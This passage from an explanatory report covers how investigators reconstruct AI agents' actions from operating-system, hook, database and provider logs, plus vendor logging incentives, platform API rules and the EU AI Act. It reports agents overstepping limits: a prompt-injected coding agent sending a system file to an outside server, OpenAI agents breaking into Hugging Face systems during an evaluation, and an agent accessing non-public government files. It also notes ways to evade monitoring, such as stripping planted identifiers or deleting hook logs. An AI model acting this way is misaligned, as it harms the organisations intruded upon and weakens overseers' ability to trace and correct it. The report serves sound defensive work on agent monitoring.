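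This rule fails when an upload is still running after the user has clicked on something else. UIScope therefore also records which interface event was current when the program opened each connection or file, and attributes later activity on that connection or file to the same event. The table gives the share of system events that UIScope attributed correctly:

| Test | By time alone | With the rule for connections and files |
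|---|---|---|
| 12 desktop applications | 97.41% | 99.97% |
| Chrome, 10 websites for 10 seconds each | 88.57% | 94.20% |
| Chrome, 30 websites for 30 seconds each | 77.98% | 86.55% |

The 2δλ formula predicts the decline in Chrome. More open websites produce more background events, so more of these events fall into the interval after an unrelated click. The near-perfect result for desktop applications comes from scripted actions in programs with little background activity.

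Yang and colleagues describe an office worker who clicks a button labelled "Get iPad". An attacker has placed an invisible "Transfer" button over it, so the click sends the company's money to the attacker. Network records would show only that the worker's browser contacted the bank. UIScope's record would show both buttons in the same position, which suggests that the worker was tricked rather than stealing. An investigator would want the same evidence about an agent that had pressed the wrong button.

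The method is harder to apply to agents, however. UIScope assumes that only one user action happens at a time, but an agent and an employee might use the same computer simultaneously. If the agent schedules an email for five o'clock, UIScope might attribute the connection that sends it to whatever the employee clicked just before five. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that delayed actions can cause such errors. An agent that uses a scripting interface may also produce no user-interface events for UIScope to use.

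### Adding the agent's exchanges with its model

An AI agent offers another record to join, the messages between its program and the language model. *AgentSight*, the system from section 1 that filters operating-system events, also captures these messages by reading them before encryption or after decryption on the agent's computer. It links a model's reply to later system events in three ways:

- It checks whether the agent's process, or a process descended from it, caused the event.
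- It looks for events in a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply.
- It looks for file names, web addresses or commands that appear in both the reply and the event.

A second language model then reads the combined record and looks for suspicious behaviour. The time window is much shorter than in the email example, and it covers only the time after the reply. If similar events occurred four times a minute, a half-second window would contain an average of 0.03 other similar events. But a busy computer can produce thousands of system events a second, so AgentSight also needs the links between processes.

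In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions, with high confidence, as inconsistent with its stated goal. The test shows that the method can expose an attack, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often it would miss attacks or raise false alarms. Across three programming tasks, AgentSight slowed the agent by an average of 2.9%.

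A window of half a second can't connect actions that happen hours apart. Suppose the agent saves the spreadsheet at two o'clock, and at five a mail program that the agent didn't start sends every new file in the folder. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks such connections by marking processes and files. The mark passes from the agent to any process it starts, from a marked process to any file it writes, and from a marked file to any process that later reads it. Agent-Warden could therefore link the mail program to the agent. In a controlled test, it recovered a chain of this kind that was missing from the application-level trace. It slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%.

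The marks can spread too far. Once the mail program has read a marked file, any file it writes would also be marked, including copies of messages unrelated to the agent. Cui and colleagues accept some false links to avoid losing real ones. Agent-Warden doesn't interpret the agent's instructions, and it follows processes and ordinary files but not network connections. If the agent left the spreadsheet in online storage and a program on another computer retrieved it, Agent-Warden would not link the two actions.

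### The agent's trace and records from outside

The agent trace can connect the agent's actions and may contain the reason for them. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that session records from OpenClaw, an open-source agent, often let an investigator follow a user's request through the agent's reasoning to a tool call. The paper sorts actions into those the user directly requested, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those the agent began on its own, and those whose origin the evidence doesn't settle. For example, the change to the limit would be directly requested if the user wrote "Raise the limit to 15,000", but derived by the agent if the user wrote "give this customer better terms".

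Even a complete trace may not explain why the agent chose 15,000, since a language model can respond differently to the same input. A list of tool calls alone is weaker evidence because it doesn't show whether a call was justified, as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes.

Records made outside the agent don't depend on its account of events, but they may not show that an agent was involved. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes this problem at a company that sells software for searching logs and had given hundreds of its developers Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent. The company's security software couldn't distinguish the agent's actions from the developers' because the agent worked under their accounts, in programs they had started.

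Elastic solved this with hooks, points at which Cursor runs another program and gives it details of what the agent is doing. A short script records each command, file access and tool call, along with the user, the computer and the session. Elastic then copies the entries to a central store, which received over 13 million events from more than 1,100 computers in about two months. Agents had read files about four times as often as they had run commands, so an investigator with only a list of commands would have missed most of their activity.

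These records are separate from the agent's session history, but they aren't fully independent of the agent. Cursor's maker decides which events trigger a hook and what information comes with each event. To protect developers' privacy, Elastic chose not to collect instructions, model replies or file contents. A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks, and on a Mac can edit the log before Elastic copies it. Elastic therefore treats it as a warning sign when a computer remains active but its hook events stop.

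GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, collects sessions from outside agents as well as its own. Its dashboard, still in beta, collects Claude Code sessions through hooks. For Cursor and Codex, a background job on the developer's computer uploads sessions every 30 minutes. If someone deleted a session before the next upload, GitLab might never receive it. Customers can download an immutable copy of a session with GitLab's own agents, but the copy will lack anything missing from the original.

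GitLab has an advantage over most collectors of agent traces because it also hosts the projects that the agents change. It can compare a session with its own record of the resulting code. The database company in the running example could make the same comparison for credit limits, but only if its customers shared their agents' sessions, which might contain confidential instructions about other work.

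### When the records disagree

Suppose the finance department has both the agent trace and the database's log, and they don't match:

| Agent trace | Database log | Explanations to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent set the limit to 15,000 | no entry | the database delayed or later refused the change; the log doesn't cover that kind of change; the entry hasn't arrived yet |
| no contact with the database | limit changed to 15,000 | the employee made the change; the agent ran a script that its trace doesn't cover; someone altered the trace |
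| The agent set the limit to 12,500 | limit changed to 15,000 | a tool changed the figure; someone made another change afterwards; the monitor matched the wrong entry |

If two records disagree, at least one is incomplete or wrong, or the monitor has joined records of different actions. The disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which. The join is worth checking first, especially if it relied on time alone, because four competing records within a minute are enough to cause a mismatch that makes two accurate logs appear to disagree.

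A third record can rule out some explanations. If the agent trace shows no contact with the database but the operating system recorded a connection from one of the agent's processes at 14:02, the trace is probably incomplete. The connection wouldn't prove that the agent changed the limit, since it might only have read the account. To help explain the missing database entry, the department could look up the current limit. A limit of 15,000 would point to a gap in the log, unless somebody else had since made the same change.

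The database's log is normally better evidence of whether the limit changed, while the agent trace is normally better evidence of what the employee asked for. Agreement between these two records is strong evidence because different companies' software produced them. Agreement between the trace and a hook log is weaker evidence because both depend on the agent's program and could share its errors.

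### Two incidents with evidence in different organisations

When an agent affects an outside organisation, a single party may not have enough records to piece together what happened. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

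*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face in which the evidence was divided between two companies. Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack and was reconstructing the intruder's actions from its side, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its evaluation. Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the traffic that OpenAI was the company responsible. The two companies established this only when they connected their investigations, four days after the disclosure and longer after the attack itself. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face's own records presumably couldn't have shown that coordination.

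Chocron and colleagues propose joining such records by planting an identifier. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive string, such as a made-up reference code, where the agent will read it. The agent's software sends the string to the language model, and the model's provider searches its logs for the string within a narrow time window. For example, if an unknown agent kept opening customers' accounts in the database, the investigator could add a unique code to a note on one account and ask model providers to look for it. A provider might have 100,000 exchanges in the same minute, but the code should appear only in those of the agent that read the note.

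An operator who wanted to avoid detection could remove or reword unusual strings before they reached the model. For those cases, the researchers use combinations of meaningful details that the agent needs for its task, so removing them would make the agent less effective. The method requires a provider that keeps logs and cooperates, and it doesn't work for models running on the operator's own computers. The agent must also still be active, so if the finance department asks about a credit limit several weeks later, it would be too late to plant anything for the agent to read.

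Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigations can trace individual incidents, but they worry that each incident requires separate work across organisations, which may not keep pace with the number of agents. Even a fast method of matching records helps only after somebody has noticed that there are records to match.

The second incident involved a government portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines accessed non-public files there on 18 June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agency was notified only on 10 September, 84 days later. The two dates don't show how much of the delay came from discovering the access and how much from reporting it. OpenAI would have held the record of the agent's session, and the portal would have held any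 log of its requests. If the portal kept its logs for 180 days, the entries would still have existed in September, but if it kept them for 30 days, they would have been deleted by 18 July, nearly eight weeks before the agency was notified.

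## What leads software makers to expose more or less of what happens in their products?

When a credit limit changes, a customer database logs the old and new values only if its maker has paid a programmer to write the code for it. Buyers usually choose a database for what it lets them do, so work on logging competes with features that sell better. Cheikes and Gertner observed that makers build an interface for outside programs only when there is a "compelling business need".

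Apple's recordable applications could report users' actions as scripting commands. An O'Reilly guide to AppleScript reports that very few scriptable applications were also recordable on the later Mac OS X. Even the Finder lost the feature in early versions of the system. Developers who built an application in Apple's factored style could add recording with little extra work, but those with an older application might have had to rebuild it.

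Buyers also had trouble rewarding developers who made their applications recordable. A scriptable application came with a dictionary of its commands that buyers could read, but O'Reilly's *Modes of Scriptability* explains that the only way to find out whether an application was recordable, and how far, was to try recording it. Many event logs today also have to be tried before a buyer can tell what they record. A company may not discover that its database's log omits old values until the finance department needs one.

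### How accessibility law opened the screen

Accessibility law gave software makers a reason to expose some of what happens in their products. Under US rules published in 2000, federal agencies had to provide technology that people with disabilities could use, and those people could sue an agency that didn't. Cheikes and Gertner called the rules a "big stick" because companies that wanted to sell to the government had to make their products accessible. Microsoft, Sun and the developers of GNOME, a desktop for Unix and Linux, were building interfaces for assistive programs.

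Accessibility interfaces also suit monitoring software. To help a blind employee change the credit limit, a screen reader has to find the field, read the 10,000 in it and detect when the figure changes. A voice-control program also has to enter 15,000 and press Save. Together, the two programs need an application that outside software can inspect, observe and operate, as Ritter and Koedinger's tutor did. MITRE's WOSIT used two protocols from accessibility research that Georgia Tech researchers had developed for Mercator, a project to give the X Window System a nonvisual interface.

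Accessibility rules give makers no reason to keep a history of changes, because a screen-reader user needs a field's name and current value, but not last week's value or the name of the person who changed it. The rules do make it harder for makers to close the screen to outside programs, since blocking every program that uses the accessibility interface would also lock out people who depend on screen readers. A maker can restrict a web API without that consequence.

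### The log that revealed a break-in

Even after building a detailed log, a maker may charge extra for it. In May and June 2023, intruders read mail in the Exchange Online mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. They used a stolen Microsoft signing key to create sign-in tokens that Exchange Online accepted. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, links the intruders to China and says they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

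The State Department was the first victim to notice the intrusion. Its security team had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", based on MailItemsAccessed, the record of opened messages described in section 2. The department had that record only because it had bought a G5 licence, which included Microsoft's premium auditing service, so an agency with a basic licence could not have set up the same alert.

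The activity behind the alert could have been normal, the rule had raised false alarms before, and the department rated the alert as moderate. The department still investigated and contacted Microsoft, which then identified 21 more affected organisations. One customer's paid log therefore helped many others. Customers deciding whether to buy the premium service normally consider only their own benefit, so charging for such logs probably means too few customers have them.

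The Cyber Safety Review Board said of selling detailed security logs as an extra, "This course of business should stop." It recommended that cloud companies log all access to customers' business data, including their own access, and give customers the records at no extra charge for at least six months. It also wanted customers' logs to link all the tokens that come from one sign-in. A monitor could then group an agent's requests by sign-in even if they used different tokens.

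Pricing doesn't explain every gap in the evidence. Microsoft had no logs showing how or when the intruders stole the key. It based its published start date for the intrusion on logs that it normally kept for 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun earlier.

In July 2023, soon after disclosing the intrusion, Microsoft announced that it would widen access to its logs. It later listed 30 additional logs for standard-plan customers, including MailItemsAccessed and records of sent messages, mailbox searches and messages read in Teams, its chat service. It also extended the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities*, selected federal agencies tested the new logs for six months before Microsoft offered them to every agency that used its auditing service. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said Microsoft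 would turn the logs on automatically (The Hacker News, 2024).

Premium customers kept the longer retention and faster exports described in section 2. A company on the standard plan could now see which messages the agent opened before raising the limit, if the company checked the logs within 180 days. Microsoft cautions that logs don't prevent attacks. Logs can still help shorten an attack, as the State Department's alert did.

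### Slack's limits on copied messages

A maker may also restrict information because a competitor could use it. Slack, owned by the business-software company Salesforce, changed the terms of its API on 29 May 2025. The new terms applied immediately to new applications and from 30 June to existing ones. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) explains that they prohibited exporting data in bulk, making lasting copies, archives or indexes of it, and using it in large language models.

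Many products had relied on such copies. Glean, for example, sells an AI search tool that indexes a company's applications so employees can search them together. Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025), a Reuters story, reported that Glean and other applications could no longer store Slack data for long periods.

Slack said in its *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) that it wanted to protect customer data and strengthen the platform's security. Its *Updates to our API Program* connected the change to advances in AI. The concern about customer data is real, because an outside index is a second copy of a company's private conversations, and a message that an employee deletes from Slack may remain there.

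Critics suspected that Salesforce had a commercial motive for restricting access to Slack data. Tech Trenches' blog post *Salesforce Locked Slack for Privacy, Then Opened It for a Partner* (2026) reports that Glean warned customers the change would make it harder to combine their data with an AI product of their choice. Wyatt Mayham, who runs an AI consultancy, described the change as "pulling up the ladder". Slack's own AI continued to read customers' message histories, and in June 2026 Slack and Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which reads a channel's history.

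The blog goes too far in arguing that the exposure is identical and only the reader has changed, because an agent that reads one channel doesn't necessarily create a permanent index of the whole workspace. But Claude Tag keeps context over time and, with an administrator's permission, can learn from other channels, so privacy alone doesn't explain which access Slack allows. Slack executive Rob Seaman said in 2025 that the company wasn't blocking outside AI altogether and wanted Slack to become a hub for it. That position is compatible with protecting customers, but it also lets Slack influence which AI companies can compete there.

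The restriction affects monitors as well as search products. Suppose the agent discusses the credit limit with one of the employee's colleagues in Slack, and the company wants an outside monitor to keep the conversation for a year. Using the ordinary API for this could violate the ban on lasting copies. In October 2025, Slack (2025) announced a limited release of its Real-Time Search API and general availability of its Data Access API. Searching when a question arises avoids storing a second copy, but a search can't recover a message that somebody has since deleted.

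Other companies restrict agents more directly. UA.News' *Yelp, Delta and banks restrict AI agents on their services*, a summary of reporting by The Verge, reports that Yelp admits agents only under a paid data licence and Delta doesn't let them book flights. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab block agents from customers' accounts and cite security. A blocked agent leaves no actions to record unless it gets in by passing as a person, in which case the record is misleading. The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reports that Salesforce planned to make customers register outside agents, as a step toward charging for their use. Such a register could also help an investigator find out whose agent made a change.

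### Do interfaces for agents bring better records?

Software makers now have a business reason to open their products to agents, because customers want agents that can work in them. Apple's App Intents framework lets developers describe actions in their applications so that Siri, Shortcuts and other parts of the operating system can run them. Android's AppFunctions lets an application offer functions to assistants and agents on the device. WebMCP, the draft from section 3, does the same for web pages. If the customer database offered a "set credit limit" action through one of these, it would receive a named command with the account and the figure 15,000, instead of the clicks a screen-level agent would send.

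These interfaces mainly define what an agent can do. A developer can offer the action without reporting the old limit, recording refused attempts or keeping any log. App Intents does have a feature that resembles Apple's old idea of recording. When a user performs an action on the screen, the application can "donate" the matching intent to the system, which can use it to make suggestions. But donation is optional, and Apple didn't design it to give an outside monitor a complete history.

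Under a clause Google published in November 2026, AI-driven tools must connect to Workspace through Google's own MCP servers or its command-line program from 1 February 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods* quotes Google's explanation that it built the older APIs "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent". Google also cites API abuse and unintended large-scale data transfers as reasons for a new system of usage limits.

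Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) describes several measures that affect both the record and the control of an agent:

| Measure | Effect on the record | Effect on control |
|---|---|---|
| Separate OAuth client IDs for agents | distinguishes agents from ordinary applications | lets Google apply different rules to agents |
| Confirmation before sensitive actions | could show that a person approved the action, if Google logs the approval | lets the person stop it |
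| Quotas and charges | requires a count of requests | limits how much an agent can do |
| Revocation by administrators | could show when access ended, if Google logs it | stops further access |

The client IDs most clearly help a monitor, although an ID may identify only the agent product and not the particular run. The other measures mostly add control. To charge for requests, Google needs to know how many there were and which project made them, but not what a spreadsheet cell contained before the agent changed it.

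A software maker's control over agents can also keep some of their work out of the new record. Smith (2026) points out in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* that the Gmail server can create a draft but can't send it, because Google offers the sending tools only to partners. In the running example, an agent without partner access would draft the email about the new terms, and the employee would have to send it. The mail log would correctly name the employee as the sender, but an investigator would need other entries to learn that the agent wrote the terms. If the agent instead pressed Send in the employee's browser, Google would receive the employee's cookie rather than the agent's client ID.

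The older route may not disappear in February, either. Gerke reports in *Google zieht die Zügel an* that agents that keep using the ordinary APIs will be held to the free quota, even on a paid plan. A small agent might therefore keep working within that quota, although doing so would violate the terms.

The quotas could apply to monitors too, since the clause covers any tool driven by an AI model. The free tier allows 5,000 requests a day for each project and service. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 changes a day in Google Drive, and a language-model monitor in the same project reads each file's details before and after every change:

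```
2,000 changes + (2 × 2,000) readings = 6,000 requests
```

The agent would stay within the free tier on its own but exceed it with its monitor. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the charges at 10 to 50 cents per thousand requests, so the whole day's work would cost between $0.60 and $3. That is unlikely to stop a company from monitoring its agents. Parekh sees the rule as an opening bid in a negotiation over who gets paid when agents use other companies' services.

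Google's new limits on storage may matter more. According to Help Net Security, its terms forbid AI tools from permanently storing raw Workspace data, and require their providers to delete user data when a customer disconnects the tool or revokes its access. A company that discovers a wrong credit limit might revoke the agent's access at once. If the provider's copy of the session contained Workspace data, the provider might then have to delete evidence the company needed, so the company should export the session first.

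### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some AI systems to keep logs, but its duties are narrower than they first appear. They apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in employment, education, credit and other areas:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | the provider, by way of the system's design | the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life |
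| 19 | the provider, usually the system's developer | keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | the deployer, the organisation that uses the system | keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 covers events that help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after its sale and monitor its operation. For most systems, it doesn't list the fields a log entry must contain, so it doesn't specifically require the old credit limit. Other laws can change the retention period. Several of the products in section 2 keep their logs for 180 days, slightly less than the six-month minimum, so a company that relied on one of those logs to meet the duty would have to export the entries before they expired.

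These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery.

Whether the duties cover the agent in the running example depends on what it does and who the customer is. The list of high-risk uses includes evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals. If the agent decided whether a private customer deserved a limit of 15,000, it would probably count as high-risk. If it only entered a figure that the employee had chosen, or the customer was a company, it probably wouldn't.

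Even when the agent is high-risk, the logging duties don't automatically extend to the customer database, because its maker doesn't become the provider of a high-risk AI system just because a customer's agent uses its software. The law can therefore require a good agent trace while the database logs only "record updated". Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with suppliers of its tools and components on the information and technical access it needs. That could help when the database's maker supplies a tool for the agent, but it's a weak basis for demanding better logs from every application the agent opens.

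Standards may fill in some of the detail. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, are developing ISO/IEC 24970 on logging by AI systems, and in 2025 it reached the stage where national bodies vote on a draft. It also covers the AI system, not the ordinary software around it. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026. In a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation, its cybersecurity centre also asked how organisations could log agents' actions reliably and connect them to a person's approval. The centre was seeking comments on a possible project, and the paper imposed no duty on software makers.

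### Privacy and workers' objections to fuller logs

Fuller logs contain more personal data. A database that logs the old values of every field still holds a customer's former address after an employee corrects the record. EU data-protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what their purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary, so the chance that data might be useful later is a poor reason to store everything.

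Records of access can also protect customers. If the agent opened forty accounts to find one, it is in the other customers' interest that the company can find out. A log can record which accounts the agent opened without copying their contents. The company could keep the account identifiers for a year, keep old and new values only for important fields such as credit limits, and delete screenshots after a few days. Some investigations would then have no screenshots, but most questions about who changed a limit can be answered without them.

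Employees object that a log of their agent's actions also records their own behaviour. Each request is timestamped, so an employer could measure how quickly someone works, how often they hand a task to an agent and how many mistakes they correct. The concern is realistic. In December 2024, the French data-protection authority, the CNIL, announced that it had fined a property company 40,000 euros for excessive surveillance of its staff. Among other things, the company's software had counted periods without keyboard or mouse activity and taken regular screenshots.

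The separate desktop suggested in section 5 would reduce the risk. Employers can also tell staff what the logs contain and forbid managers from using them to assess performance. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, although it doesn't give workers a veto over the logs.

The hardest decision is how to handle the employee's instructions. Elastic left them out of its central store to protect developers' privacy, but the finance department would need them to find out whether the employee asked for 12,500 or 15,000. A company could store the instructions separately and open them only when somebody disputes a particular change and the employee or a staff representative is present.
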